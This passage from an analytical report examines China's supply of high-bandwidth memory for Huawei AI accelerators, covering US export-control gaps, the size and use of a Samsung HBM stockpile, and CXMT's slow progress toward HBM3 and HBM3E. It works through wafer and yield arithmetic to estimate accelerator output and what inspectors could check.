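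These controls have large gaps. The rule exempts toolmakers in listed countries that have their own export controls, and Patel and colleagues note that Washington routinely exempts Japanese and Dutch companies. They report that CXMT could still buy leading TSV equipment from Japanese suppliers in 2025. It could not buy the newest South Korean machines for bonding HBM3, but older ones would bond it more slowly at little extra cost. Epoch AI likewise lists TSV etching tools from the American firm Lam Research as controlled and those from Tokyo Electron as uncontrolled.

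The Bureau could have closed some of these gaps by adding CXMT to the Entity List, which requires a licence to send American goods to the companies on it. On the same day, it added a group of Chinese chip companies under a new provision that extends the licence requirement to many foreign-made tools. Exporters were to assume that a tool of a specified type was covered if it contained even one chip. But the exempt countries were largely outside this provision, so listing CXMT would have hurt it without cutting it off completely.

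The December rule gives no reason for leaving CXMT out. Patel and colleagues call the omission a failure of the Biden administration. They also report that CXMT had expected to be listed and bought several years' worth of tools in 2024, which would have reduced the effect of a listing.

Reuters reported in June 2026 that the Trump administration had held off from listing CXMT, the AI company DeepSeek and more than 100 other firms that officials had flagged as security risks (recounted in Shepardson 2026, *Trump’s Commerce chief Lutnick criticized over chip exports after Nvidia CEO resignation*). By 12 November the government had not announced an addition to the list since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade. CXMT's absence in 2026 is therefore part of a general freeze and is weak evidence of what officials think of its HBM. The freeze cannot explain the decision not to list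 CXMT in 2024, when the Bureau was adding companies, and the motive for that decision remains unclear.

Pressure for a listing continued on 12 November, when Senator Tom Cotton, the Republican chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, urged the Commerce Department to bar CXMT from the American market and deny it American technology.

CXMT is on a different American list, the Pentagon's list of Chinese companies with alleged military ties. It sued in a Washington federal court in late August 2026 to have its name removed, according to *CXMT joins growing list of Chinese tech firms suing US Pentagon* (2026). A Chinese compliance lawyer quoted there expected the case to test whether broad links to the industry ministry or the state-asset regulator are enough to justify the label. *CXMT's global DRAM push runs into US curbs* (Wang, 2026) connects the suit with the company's hopes of using the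 worldwide memory shortage to expand abroad. The Pentagon's list does not itself require a licence for chipmaking tools, so mistaking it for the Entity List would distort estimates of how fast CXMT can grow.

In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) amended and clarified parts of the December package, which included the HBM rule. A month later, its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) corrected the licence requirement for the category of chips that includes HBM. American rules still restricted foreign HBM in early December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *CXMT Starts Limited HBM3E Production as U.S. Rules Limit HBM Shipments* (2026).

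### Thirteen million stacks

Patel and colleagues estimate that China obtained 13 million stacks of foreign HBM. Samsung supplied 11.4 million directly, including 7 million in the month between the rule's announcement and its compliance date. The remaining 1.6 million came from other suppliers or by other routes. Each 910C uses eight stacks, so 13 million would be enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs if none were wasted.

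According to the same analysis, Samsung had largely failed to sell its HBM to Western accelerator makers and found buyers in China, who passed the stacks on to Huawei. Press reports had signalled the coming restrictions for months, so buyers had time to prepare.

Seven million stacks is a lot for one month. They contain 56 million memory dies, and a wafer has room for about 600 dies of this size. Even if every die and stack had worked, Samsung would have needed more than 90,000 wafers, plus more for the base dies. HBM takes months to make, so Samsung must have started most of these stacks well before 2 December. The figure is much easier to believe if much of the shipment was unsold stock rather than one month's output. Samsung had struggled to find customers, which would fit this explanation.

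Epoch AI also starts from 13 million stacks, but this should not count as a second confirmation, because Epoch does not describe its own counting method and may well have taken the figure from the earlier analysis. Elsewhere it gives a more cautious "more than 10 million". The difference matters a good deal after subtracting Huawei's consumption.

### How much Huawei had left

To estimate what remained at the start of 2026, Epoch AI assumes that each stack holds 16 GB and that 80% of the stacks went to Huawei. It then subtracts the memory in the Ascend chips that Huawei made in late 2024 and 2025. Huawei made about 300,000 of the older 910B, which has 64 GB, and 610,000 of the 910C, which has 128 GB.

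At Epoch's packaging yield of 80%, Huawei uses up 160 GB of memory for each working 910C and 80 GB for each working 910B. The calculation runs as follows:

| Step | Million GB |
|---|---|
| 13 million stacks of 16 GB | 208.0 |
| Huawei's share, 80% | 166.4 |
| Used for 300,000 910Bs | −24.0 |
| Used for 610,000 910Cs | −97.6 |
| Left at the start of 2026 | 44.8 |

Dividing 44.8 million GB by 160 GB gives 280,000 more 910Cs, which is Epoch's result.

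The remainder is a small difference between two large numbers, so a modest error in either changes it considerably. If Huawei received 70% of the stacks, it would have started with 145.6 million GB and had 24 million GB left, enough for 150,000 910Cs. At 90%, it would have had 65.6 million GB left, enough for 410,000. Each percentage point of Huawei's share changes the number of accelerators the remainder could supply by 13,000.

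The packaging yield matters just as much. Let s be Huawei's share and y the packaging yield. The working chips that Huawei has already made contain 97.28 million GB, so the number of further 910Cs, in millions, is:

N = (208 × s × y − 97.28) ÷ 128

The share and the yield appear only multiplied together, so lowering either from 80% to 70% has the same effect.

| Huawei's share | 70% packaging yield | 80% packaging yield | 90% packaging yield |
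|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 36,000 | 150,000 | 264,000 |
| 80% | 150,000 | 280,000 | 410,000 |
| 90% | 264,000 | 410,000 | 556,000 |

None of these combinations is absurd, and the highest result is about fifteen times the lowest. The size of the original stockpile is also uncertain. If it was 10 million stacks instead of 13 million, and Epoch's other assumptions are unchanged, only enough memory for 40,000 910Cs would have been left.

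Epoch's estimate also depends on when the count begins. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. Samsung had delivered 4.4 million of its stacks outside the December rush, and some of the earlier ones may already have been in accelerators by the end of 2024. If every Ascend from both years drew on the same 13 million stacks, Huawei would have used about 9.8 million, including packaging losses, of the 10.4 million in its 80% share. That would leave enough for fewer than 60,000 more 910Cs.

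Different assumptions about when Huawei used its foreign HBM probably account for much of the disagreement between the two groups. Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to run out by the end of 2025, while Epoch puts the end of the stockpile in 2026. Their estimates can therefore differ by a few hundred thousand accelerators even if they agree on the 13 million stacks. A verification agreement would need to set a date for the opening stock and require a declaration of every stack held on that date, including those in half-finished packages.

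Much of the old stock might be gone by the time any agreement took effect. Inspectors could then count what remained in the warehouses without reconstructing what Samsung had sold years before, though the historical figure would still help them judge whether the declaration was complete. If the estimate of 13 million stacks is 10% too low, it omits 1.3 million, enough for 130,000 910Cs after packaging losses. Someone could hide a reserve of that size without contradicting any public number.

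A hidden reserve of HBM2E would have limited uses, though, because the 16 GB stacks fit the 910C but not the 950DT. Huawei could use them only while it had suitable logic dies. Patel and colleagues expected its stock of 910C logic dies from TSMC to run out by the middle of 2026, after which it would depend on SMIC for more. Inspectors who found few HBM2E stacks should therefore also check whether anyone was still making logic dies for them.

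### Memory that arrived after the controls

Foreign memory continued to reach China after the deadline. The best-known allegations concern CoAsia Electronics and Faraday, which Epoch AI describes as Samsung distributors. Patel and colleagues allege that the two companies supplied China with packages that combined non-working chips with HBM, which would have been the valuable part.

If the allegation is true, the scheme exploited the different treatment of loose and packaged memory. A package with a working processor falls outside the HBM control, and if the processor has little computing power, it also falls below the limits for AI chips. It is doubtful that a package with a dead processor qualifies for the exclusion, which requires that the package's main function be processing. But a customs officer cannot tell from the outside whether the processor works.

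Patel and colleagues say they described the scheme privately in January 2025 and later in public. By September they believed it had stopped, because the companies' revenue had returned to normal, though they thought other sources might remain.

Epoch AI estimates quantities from the same kind of evidence. Both companies publish their revenue every month. Epoch treats any revenue above a baseline for ordinary business as sales of smuggled HBM and divides it by an assumed price of $15 per GB. It assigns 80% of the result to Huawei, in line with the company's share of Chinese AI computing production.

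For example, $100 million of revenue above the baseline would mean about 6.7 million GB, of which Huawei would receive 5.3 million. Because 20% is lost in packaging, each working 950DT with 96 GB uses up 120 GB, so Huawei could build about 44,000 of them.

Using this method, Epoch concludes that HBM smuggled in 2025 went into that year's 910Cs, leaving about 150,000 chips' worth of the old stockpile for 2026. This raises the 910C figure from 280,000 to 430,000. The HBM estimated to be smuggled in 2026 is enough for 80,000 950DTs. Working backwards from the two smuggling estimates with the same packaging yield gives roughly $450 million of suspicious revenue in 2025 and $180 million in 2026.

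Epoch calls the estimate highly speculative and says readers should treat it as a scenario, with good reason. Revenue can rise because a company wins a new customer, raises its prices or brings a delivery forward, and how much of the rise looks suspicious depends on the baseline. The method also misses any smuggler other than these two companies, so the total could be too low as well as too high.

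The assumed price may be the weakest part of the estimate. Epoch describes $15 per GB as very conservative in a different calculation, of what an enormous smuggling operation would cost. A low price is cautious there because it keeps the cost down. Using the same low price to convert revenue into memory makes the quantity larger.

At $15 per GB, a 24 GB stack costs $360. That fits the Shenzhen broker's price for HBM3E in late 2025, but not the price of about $4,000 per unit in November 2026. If a unit is one 24 GB stack, $4,000 is $167 per GB, and $180 million would buy enough memory for only about 7,000 950DTs instead of 80,000. The actual reduction is probably smaller, because most of the price increase came during the year and because a distributor may charge much less than the last broker in the chain. Still, an estimate for 2026 should use 2026 prices from the same stage of the trade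 as the revenue.

Smuggled stacks also complicate a material balance because no one will declare them as imports. If they go into undeclared accelerators, the declared figures still balance, as they would with the output of a secret factory. If Huawei put 300,000 smuggled stacks into declared accelerators, declared use would exceed declared supply by that number and inspectors would notice. To hide smuggling, a country would therefore have to hide the accelerators as well or inflate another entry, such as the opening stock. Inflating the opening stock is much easier when its true size is uncertain.

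### What South Korean records could confirm

If the estimate is right, about 88% of the stockpile came directly from one South Korean company, Samsung, which means the estimate can be checked without access to China. Patel and colleagues cite their own research for the Samsung figures, so comparing them with official records would be very useful.

Trade statistics are one way to check these shipments. Samsung's prices are not public, but at $15 per GB, a 16 GB stack would be worth $240 and 7 million stacks about $1.7 billion. Even at half that price, the shipments would total more than $800 million in one month. South Korea's memory chip exports to China should show a rise of that size in December 2024, followed by a drop in January.

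A bulge in the export data would not by itself prove the number. Export categories for chips are usually broader than HBM, so the totals would also include ordinary DRAM, whose price and volume change from month to month. Samsung and SK Hynix also have memory plants in China, as Downing notes, and shipments between a company's own factories could appear in the same totals. Some stacks may have travelled through Hong Kong or another country. Value per kilogram would help separate these cases, because HBM costs far more by weight than most memory. A sharp rise in both total value and value per kilogram in the same month would be good evidence of a large HBM shipment.

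Samsung's published accounts have a different weakness, which is that they would not normally give both the price and the number of stacks sold. Sales of this size should raise its memory revenue in the last quarter of 2024 and reduce its stock of finished goods, especially if much of the HBM had been sitting unsold. But an extra $1.7 billion in revenue could mean 7 million stacks at about $240 each or 3.5 million at about $480. The accounts would therefore be more useful for ruling out an estimate than for confirming one. If total HBM revenue for the quarter were too small to cover 7 million stacks at any reasonable price, that estimate would have to be wrong.

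Samsung's shipment records would be the decisive evidence, and they should give the number of stacks, their generation and the first buyer. South Korea could ask for these records as part of an agreement, or Samsung could provide them voluntarily. Samsung might be reluctant to share them, even though sales before 31 December were legal, because they would show how much it sold to Huawei's suppliers in the last month before that date.

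Such records would establish how many Samsung stacks entered China and roughly when. They would not cover the remaining 1.6 million stacks from other sources, or show how the first buyers divided the memory between Huawei and its rivals. Epoch's estimate ranges from 150,000 to 410,000 accelerators depending on that division alone. Inspectors would need the buyers' sales records to determine it, and those are in China.

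## Dating CXMT's progress from HBM2 to HBM3E

As the foreign stockpile runs down, China's supply of HBM increasingly depends on CXMT. The company publishes no figures for its HBM output, and its listing prospectus does not mention HBM. Outsiders follow its progress mostly through anonymously sourced press reports, in which "production" can mean anything from a few test stacks to a full factory line.

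### Five stages of production

A manufacturer first sends samples, a few stacks that a chip designer can try with its processor. The samples show that the design can work, but the manufacturer may have picked them from a batch in which many others failed. The chip designer then begins qualification, a long series of speed, heat and reliability tests, before deciding whether to use the memory in its products.

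In trial production, the manufacturer runs wafers through its line to find problems. Engineers also call this risk production, because the manufacturer pays for the wafers before anyone has approved the result. In limited production, it sells small numbers of stacks for use in finished products. In volume production, it steadily supplies a large part of what customers need.

These stages often overlap, and the industry has no agreed number of wafers at which "mass production" begins. In early December 2026 CXMT's record looked like this:

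| Stage | HBM2 | HBM3 | HBM3E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples | Unclear | By October 2025 | By August 2026 |
| Customer qualification | Unclear | Early tests by January 2026, result unknown | Tests by August 2026, result unknown |
| Trial production | Unclear | After mid-July 2026 | By August 2026 |
| Limited production | Possibly from December 2024 | Unclear | Due by late December 2026, possibly begun |
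| Volume production | Not by late November 2026 | Not by late November 2026 | Expansion planned for 2027 |

### HBM2 and HBM2E

The claim that CXMT was making HBM2 comes from a Citigroup analysis from around the end of 2024, which AleksandarK relayed in *CXMT Achieves 80% Yield for DDR5 Chips*. Wang and colleagues estimate that a year later CXMT still had less than 2% of its wafer capacity in HBM of any kind, so if HBM2 production had started by the time of Citigroup's analysis, it stayed small.

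HBM2E would have been more useful to Huawei, because the 910C was designed for it. But the 2025 reports skipped to HBM3, and it is unclear whether CXMT ever made HBM2E in more than test quantities. Inspectors would have to ask, and they should also ask JHICC, a smaller Chinese DRAM maker that was working on HBM2 with older processes in January 2026, according to TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026).

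### HBM3 and the 60,000 wafers

In June 2025 CXMT was planning to deliver HBM3 samples by the end of the year, according to *CXMT's surprise HBM3 sprint puts Samsung, SK Hynix on alert*, an article in the Taiwanese trade publication DIGITIMES. By October it had sent samples to Huawei and its partners, according to unnamed sources in DIGITIMES's *CXMT, Huawei align on HBM3 ahead of China's 2026 AI memory leap*, and it intended to begin mass production in 2026. The same article reported that, to prepare for larger output, CXMT had passed its base-die technology to contract manufacturers such as Nexchip, a foundry backed by the Hefei authorities, and was due to open a packaging plant in Shanghai by the end of 2025.

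The plan for 2026 was still in place in January, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production*. TrendForce's analysts were less optimistic that month. They placed CXMT in early verification, which corresponds to the start of qualification, and wrote that technical barriers and "localization mandates" were delaying mass production. The mandates presumably push CXMT to buy Chinese equipment and materials, which may not work as well as foreign ones.

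In February, Wccftech's *China largest memory manufacturer CXMT plans to allocate a large chunk* relayed a much larger figure from the South Korean newspaper MK, which reported that CXMT would devote 20% of its production, about 60,000 wafers, to HBM3. The figure must be monthly, since forecasts put CXMT's total capacity for 2026 at about 300,000 wafers a month, and 20% of that is 60,000. Digital Today, another South Korean outlet, repeated the figure and gave the end of 2026 as the target for mass production. Newsquawk's *China's CXMT plans to mass-produce 12-high HBM next year* relayed a similar account from ET News, whose industry sources expected eight-die stacks in 2026 and twelve-die stacks in 2027.

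The 60,000 wafers were a plan, and it would be expensive to carry out. Wang and colleagues estimate that ordinary DRAM gives CXMT more than three times as many bits per wafer as HBM, at higher profit margins. If CXMT moved a fifth of its wafers to HBM, it would lose a fifth of its ordinary memory output and get less than a third as many bits of HBM in return. Memory prices were rising steeply in 2026, so CXMT had a commercial reason to go slowly even if the technology had been ready. The government may push CXMT to move faster, but even allowing for that, Wang and colleagues expect it to use only about 30,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2026 and 55,000 a year later.

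By April the schedule had slipped. *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* (Mujtaba) relays a ZDNet Korea report that CXMT had missed its target of the first half of 2026 and had not ordered supplies for mass production, having only enough for samples. An unnamed industry source thought mass production in 2026 unlikely. *CXMT HBM3 timeline slips, mass production unlikely in 2026* (Tsai) also cites South Korean media, so it is probably based on the same report.

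This is better evidence about quantity than the February plan. A factory cannot process 60,000 wafers a month without buying materials for them, and its suppliers would notice. It could order more later, but a plant that had bought only enough for samples in April was unlikely to be running at that rate by the summer.

In late July, Edaily, a South Korean business newspaper, reported that CXMT was still at the sample stage for HBM3. Later that summer or in the autumn, DIGITIMES reported that trial production had begun and that the initial yield was a problem.

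### HBM3E

By then CXMT may have been losing interest in HBM3. In June, Wang and colleagues saw a growing chance that CXMT would skip it for HBM3E, because customers would want faster memory by 2027. Ten days later, the South Korean broker Hana Securities called this likely in *HBM 기술 개발 현황과 기업 History* (2026). The report's reasoning and capacity forecast are so close to Wang and colleagues' that it should not count as separate evidence.

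On 31 August, The Information reported that CXMT was making HBM3E in small quantities. Its two unnamed sources said that Cambricon and T-Head, Alibaba's chip unit, were testing the memory with their processors and could use it in products as early as 2027. CXMT planned to expand production that year. The Investor, a South Korean business site, noted that none of the three companies had confirmed the report and that CXMT had not disclosed the volume, the yield or whether any customer had qualified the memory.

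Other outlets repeated the story within days, including Reuters in *China's CXMT makes breakthrough in advanced memory chips, the Information reports*. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* described the "small quantities" as risk production, which is a reasonable reading, but all these articles rely on the same two people.

Two months later, production was still expected rather than under way. *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) reports that two people told Reuters on 28 October that CXMT had sent HBM3E samples to several Chinese chip designers. One of the two people expected limited production to begin within two months. This is consistent with the August report if the August stacks were samples or trial output. In that case, counting them as commercial supply would have dated that supply at least two months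 too early.

The two months end in late December. On 25 November, Downing found no Chinese manufacturer producing HBM in volume, which does not rule out limited production. In early December, EconoTimes reported that CXMT was already making HBM3E in limited amounts. The article gave no source or starting date, and its yield figures match those from October. Production may have begun, but the article is weak evidence for it.

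The October report also gives the most recent yield figures, 20% to 30% for CXMT and about 70% for SK Hynix. CXMT did not respond to questions, and SK Hynix did not immediately comment on its own figure. At a yield of 25%, CXMT has to process 2.8 times as much material as SK Hynix for each working unit.

Reuters defines yield as the share of chips from a production line that meet specifications, but doesn't specify which stage of production its figure covers. If it covers the whole process, about 25 of every 100 memory dies end up in a working stack, close to what Wang and colleagues modelled for CXMT's HBM3. If it covers only stacking, and only 35% of dies pass the wafer test before stacking, fewer than 9 in 100 do. The match with the earlier model suggests that the figure covers the whole process.

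CXMT had also sent out two versions of the memory, a standard design and one modified to raise the yield. The design was therefore not yet final in October, and customers may have to repeat some tests if CXMT chooses the modified version.

In tests, the memory performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 than its HBM3E, according to one of the two people. SK Hynix's HBM3 delivers 819 GB/s per stack at its full rated speed, so four stacks would give an accelerator about 3.3 TB/s, short of the 4 TB/s that Huawei advertises for the 950DT. Neither The Information nor Reuters named Huawei among the companies testing CXMT's HBM3E, so Huawei may be waiting for better memory. Wang and colleagues expect Huawei and CXMT to make up the difference in bandwidth by developing custom HBM that departs from the industry standards. This custom HBM might not be named after any standard generation, so a declaration that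 listed only HBM3 and HBM3E could omit it.

### Why so few stacks work

CXMT makes most of its DRAM on its fourth-generation process, which is roughly equivalent to the leading manufacturers' 1z process. Wang and colleagues suspect that CXMT's yields are still below the 85% to 90% usual for a mature version of that process. HBM lowers yields further because its dies are larger and must meet stricter performance requirements.

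The simple defect model used above for logic dies gives an idea of how much size matters. At the densities that SemiAnalysis reports for one manufacturer, a 16-gigabit die covers about 54 mm² as ordinary DRAM and 100 mm² as HBM, or 1.85 times as much. If y is the yield of the ordinary die, the yield of the larger one at the same defect density is y^1.85:

- If 80% of ordinary dies work, 66% of HBM dies should.
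- If 50% of ordinary dies work, only 28% of HBM dies should.

Size alone could therefore explain a die yield of 35% if CXMT's ordinary yield were about 57%. If the ordinary yield is nearer 80%, much of the loss must have other causes, such as the stricter specifications or damage from forming the TSVs.

A newer process would store more data in the same area. CXMT's next generation corresponds to 1a, which Micron made without extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, the most advanced method of printing circuits. CXMT could in principle do the same, but Wang and colleagues expect design and manufacture to be harder, with lower yields at first.

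Stacking causes further losses because heat makes the stack's materials expand by different amounts, so the thin dies can warp or crack and the bumps between them may fail to join. In November 2025 CXMT was planning to use SK Hynix's method of joining the whole stack in one step, according to DIGITIMES's *CXMT adopts SK Hynix's MR-MUF tech to close China's HBM gap*. In June, Wang and colleagues considered it unsettled whether CXMT used this method or the one with films between the dies.

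Their yield estimates imply that CXMT loses more dies before stacking than during it, although they call stacking the major obstacle. Of every 100 dies, 65 fail at the wafer stage and about 10 more are lost in stacking. They also expect packaging to become easier to manage, since CXMT's partners face fewer export controls and have worked with the company for some time.

Going from 8 to 12 dies will still lower yield. If 70% of eight-high stacks work and each bond fails independently, each bond succeeds 95.6% of the time. A twelve-high stack would then work 59% of the time, and each failure would waste twelve dies instead of eight. The real drop is probably larger, because the dies must be thinner to fit twelve into about the same height as eight, and heat escapes less easily from the middle of the stack. Even the leading manufacturers have trouble with cracking and heat in twelve-high HBM4,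 according to Wang and colleagues.

CXMT could avoid stacking twelve dies for some customers if it uses 24-gigabit dies. Eight of these make a 24 GB stack, enough for the smaller version of the 950DT. With 16-gigabit dies, CXMT would need twelve for the same capacity. No one has published which die capacity it uses. For the larger version, twelve-high stacks would be the usual way to reach 36 GB.

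### Announced dates and later events

CXMT's DDR5, the current standard memory for computers, is a useful comparison because more is known about how its production turned out. On 24 December 2024 Shen, in *CXMT reportedly begins DDR5 mass production despite US restrictions*, cited market sources who said that mass production had begun. Citigroup put the yield at about 80%. By July 2025 there was no evidence of volume shipments, and the yield was just above 50%, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's CXMT reportedly delays mass production of DDR5 chips to late 2025*. The chips had trouble at high and low temperatures, so CXMT had to change the design and make new photomasks, the plates that carry the circuit pattern. By October, DIGITIMES was relaying Chinese reports of yields above 80%.

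CXMT reached the 80% yield most of a year after the first reports. Until then, an analyst who used that figure would have overstated the output of working dies by up to 60%, even with the right number of wafers.

| Milestone | Earlier claim | Source of the claim | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDR5 mass production | Begun by December 2024 | Unnamed market sources | No evidence of volume shipments by July 2025 |
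| HBM3 samples | Late 2025 | Trade press | Delivered by October 2025 |
| HBM3 mass production | First half of 2026 | South Korean press | No volume production by late November 2026 |
| 60,000 wafers a month for HBM3 | Planned as of February 2026 | South Korean newspaper | Suppliers' orders covered only samples in April |
| HBM3E mass production | 2026 | Analyst forecast | Limited production due by late December, expansion in 2027 |
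| HBM3E development complete | 2027 | Trade press | Samples with customers by August 2026 |

CXMT delivered its HBM3 samples on time, but when Downing wrote, nearly five months after the production target, it had still not reached volume production. This pattern is what one would expect if the chips are harder to manufacture consistently than to design. But an analyst can't just add a year to every date, since HBM3E samples arrived sooner than a plan to complete development in 2027 might have suggested, perhaps because CXMT moved engineers from HBM3.

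Some claims also become firmer as outlets repeat them. Chen's September 2025 article, *CXMT said to target 2026 HBM3E mass production*, cited a South Korean newspaper that cited SemiAnalysis. SemiAnalysis, an outside firm, had forecast that CXMT might start in 2026, but the headline presented this as CXMT's own target.

Each source sees only part of the process. A chip designer testing samples can measure their speed but can't tell how many wafers CXMT used to make them. Suppliers know what CXMT has ordered but not how many stacks work. Only CXMT and its packaging partners would know both the number of wafers used and the number of working stacks, and CXMT has reasons not to disclose them, since news of large HBM output would strengthen the case in Washington for cutting off its access to American tools. Most reports so far have been too optimistic, but a lack of announcements would not show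 that output was low.

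## Calculating accelerators from memory wafers

News reports about CXMT rarely give volumes, so analysts calculate its output from the number of wafers it uses for HBM. The calculation has two lines:

usable gigabytes = wafers × dies per wafer × gigabytes per die × wafer-test yield × stacking yield

accelerators = usable gigabytes × packaging yield ÷ gigabytes per accelerator

The first line counts memory wafers only. Base dies come from separate wafers, and a stack that fails because of its base die counts as a stacking loss. Gigabytes are a safer unit than stacks here, because a stack may hold 16, 24 or 36 GB.

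### Memory per wafer

CXMT has not published the size of its HBM dies, so the best available estimate uses the density of SK Hynix's HBM3, which Patel and colleagues put at 0.16 gigabits per mm². At that density, a 16-gigabit die, which holds 2 GB, covers 100 mm². A standard 300 mm wafer has an area of about 70,700 mm², but the curved edge and the saw lines waste some of it, so about 600 dies fit.

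Wang and colleagues modelled the two HBM yields for CXMT's eight-high HBM3. The packaging yield is Epoch AI's assumption. The accelerator is the 96 GB version of Huawei's 950DT.

| Step | Result for one wafer |
|---|---|
| 600 dies of 2 GB | 1,200 GB |
| 35% of dies pass the wafer test | 420 GB |
| 70% of stacks work | 294 GB |
| 80% of packages work | 235 GB |
| Divide by 96 GB per accelerator | 2.45 accelerators |

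One wafer therefore supplies about 294 GB of usable HBM, enough for two or three accelerators. If CXMT needs 10% more area than SK Hynix to store the same data, this falls to about 267 GB, and the larger dies would also fail more often.

The 950DT needs 24 GB stacks, which CXMT could build from eight 24-gigabit dies. At the same density, each die would cover 150 mm² and only about 400 would fit on a wafer, but each would hold 3 GB, so a wafer would still hold 1,200 GB before losses. It is unclear which die size the 35% yield describes. If it describes a 16-gigabit die, the simple defect model used earlier predicts a yield of only 21% for a 24-gigabit die, and the wafer would supply about 175 GB.

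Twelve 16-gigabit dies would also make a 24 GB stack. At the 59% stacking yield estimated earlier for twelve-high stacks, a wafer would supply about 250 GB. That is better in theory, but real twelve-high yields are probably lower. Either way, 300 GB per wafer may be somewhat optimistic for this accelerator.

### From year-end capacity to finished accelerators

Wang and colleagues estimate CXMT's monthly wafer starts as follows:

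| End of year | All DRAM | HBM | HBM share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 265,000 | 5,000 | 2% |
| 2026 | 350,000 | 30,000 | 9% |
| 2027 | 420,000 | 55,000 | 13% |
| 2028 | 500,000 | 100,000 | 20% |

Epoch AI makes two corrections that together reduce its 2026 estimate by a factor of four. Without them, multiplying the 30,000 wafers per month for 2026 by twelve would give 360,000 wafers, enough for about 880,000 accelerators.

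The first is that 30,000 is the rate CXMT should reach in December, not its average for the year. If starts grow steadily from 5,000 to 30,000 a month, the average is 17,500 and the total for the year is 210,000 wafers. Epoch AI uses the same method for the Taiwanese foundry TSMC's packaging capacity in its dataset of AI chip components, drawing a straight line between year-end figures and adding up the months.

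The second correction is for production time. Epoch AI estimates that an accelerator takes five months from wafer start to finished chip, so accelerators finished in 2026 contain memory from wafers that CXMT started between August 2025 and July 2026. On the straight-line assumption, CXMT started about 86,000 HBM wafers from January to July 2026. If its HBM capacity grew from almost nothing to 5,000 wafers a month during 2025, it would have started about 20,000 more in the last five months of that year, for a total of about 106,000.

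The five-month lag is an estimate. For Western and Taiwanese supply chains, Epoch AI assumes that HBM enters packaging about eight weeks before the finished chip ships. If Chinese packaging plants take as long, that leaves about three months to process the wafers and build the stacks. A new production line could easily be slower. With a six-month lag, only about 90,000 wafers would count towards 2026.

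The same method gives these totals for the following years:

| Year in which accelerators are finished | Year-end rate × 12 | Wafers after both corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 360,000 | 106,000 |
| 2027 | 660,000 | 385,000 |
| 2028 | 1,200,000 | 726,000 |

The corrections matter most in 2026 because CXMT plans such steep growth that year. They reduce the total by a factor of 3.4 in 2026 and by about 1.7 in 2027 and 2028. The difference between 3.4 and Epoch AI's factor of four probably comes from different assumptions about 2025. Leaving out that year's wafers would raise the factor from 3.4 to 4.2.

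Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM and all of XMC's. Epoch AI models XMC as making a tenth as much HBM as CXMT, so Huawei's total equals 85% of CXMT's output, or the HBM from about 90,000 wafers. At 2.45 accelerators per wafer, that is enough for 220,000 950DTs. Rounding Huawei's supply to 100,000 wafers would give 245,000.

A few public inputs are enough to reproduce Epoch AI's median of 240,000. Both calculations use the same wafer forecast, so this checks the arithmetic but not the forecast.

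The lag also affects any declaration of stock. On the forecast schedule, CXMT would start about 124,000 HBM wafers between August and December 2026, and none of them would be in a finished accelerator by 31 December. Huawei's share would be enough for about 258,000 950DTs, more than it would make with domestic HBM in all of 2026. A declaration that listed only finished stacks would leave out most of this memory.

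### The effect of the late start

The yields Reuters reported in October are close to the 24.5% used here, so they give little reason to change the estimate. The production dates are a bigger problem for it. Memory for accelerators finished in 2026 had to come from wafers started by the end of July, and in late October CXMT was still preparing for limited production of HBM3E. If "production" meant starting new wafers, the accelerators using that memory would be finished in the spring of 2027. If it meant making the first saleable stacks, CXMT must have started the wafers some months earlier, but packaging would still delay most of the accelerators until 2027.

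HBM3 could not fill the gap because its trial production began only after mid-July. The table shows how many 950DTs Huawei could have finished in 2026 under different assumptions about CXMT's wafer starts, with everything else unchanged.

| CXMT's HBM wafer starts | Wafers in time for 2026 | 950DTs |
|---|---|---|
| Grow steadily to 30,000 a month, as forecast | 106,000 | 220,000 |
| Stay at 5,000 a month until August | 55,000 | 114,000 |
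| Follow the forecast six months late | 36,000 | 75,000 |
| Begin in July 2026 at the forecast rate | 18,500 | 39,000 |
| Begin in August 2026 or later | 0 | 0 |

Even 5,000 wafers a month would produce about 61,000 24 GB stacks at the modelled yields, yet in April CXMT had reportedly ordered only enough supplies for samples. However, the 5,000 figure is an estimate of capacity, which CXMT could be leaving idle or using for engineering tests.

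However, Huawei's first 950DT cluster reportedly began work in November, so the company had some suitable memory. It may have used smuggled stacks, which Epoch AI counts separately, or custom memory from CXMT that did not appear in reports about HBM3 and HBM3E. Still, 240,000 is probably too high for 2026. A figure below 100,000 fits better with the reported dates and with Downing's finding that no Chinese maker had HBM in volume by late November.

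A late start also reduces output in the following year. If the whole schedule slipped by six months, the wafers available for accelerators finished in 2027 would fall from 385,000 to about 235,000. CXMT could recover some of the loss by expanding faster once its process worked, since it already has the DRAM lines.

### Forecasts in stacks, dies and gigabytes

Forecasts of China's 2026 HBM output differ widely, partly because they use different units. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make 2 million stacks. AI Frontiers wrote in February 2026 that Chinese manufacturers could make about 7 million "dies", mostly HBM3, enough for about 600,000 AI chips.

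The second forecast only works if "dies" means stacks. AI Frontiers assumes eight stacks per chip and a packaging yield of 70%:

- If it means 7 million stacks, the output is 7,000,000 × 0.70 ÷ 8 = 612,500 chips.
- If it means 7 million memory dies, they make at most 875,000 eight-high stacks, and the output is about 77,000 chips.

The first result matches the published figure, but the second is far below it. A reader who took the word literally would underestimate this forecast by a factor of eight.

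The forecasts are easier to compare in gigabytes. Both stack forecasts use the 910C as their model, so 16 GB per stack is a reasonable assumption. Epoch AI's 240,000 950DTs contain 23 million GB. Adding back the 20% lost in packaging gives 28.8 million GB, and dividing that by 0.85 gives the amount CXMT would have to produce for all its customers.

| Forecast for 2026 | As published | Million GB | Wafers at 294 GB each |
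|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | 2 million stacks | 32 | 109,000 |
| Epoch AI | 240,000 950DTs | 34 | 115,000 |
| AI Frontiers | 7 million "dies" | 112 | 381,000 |

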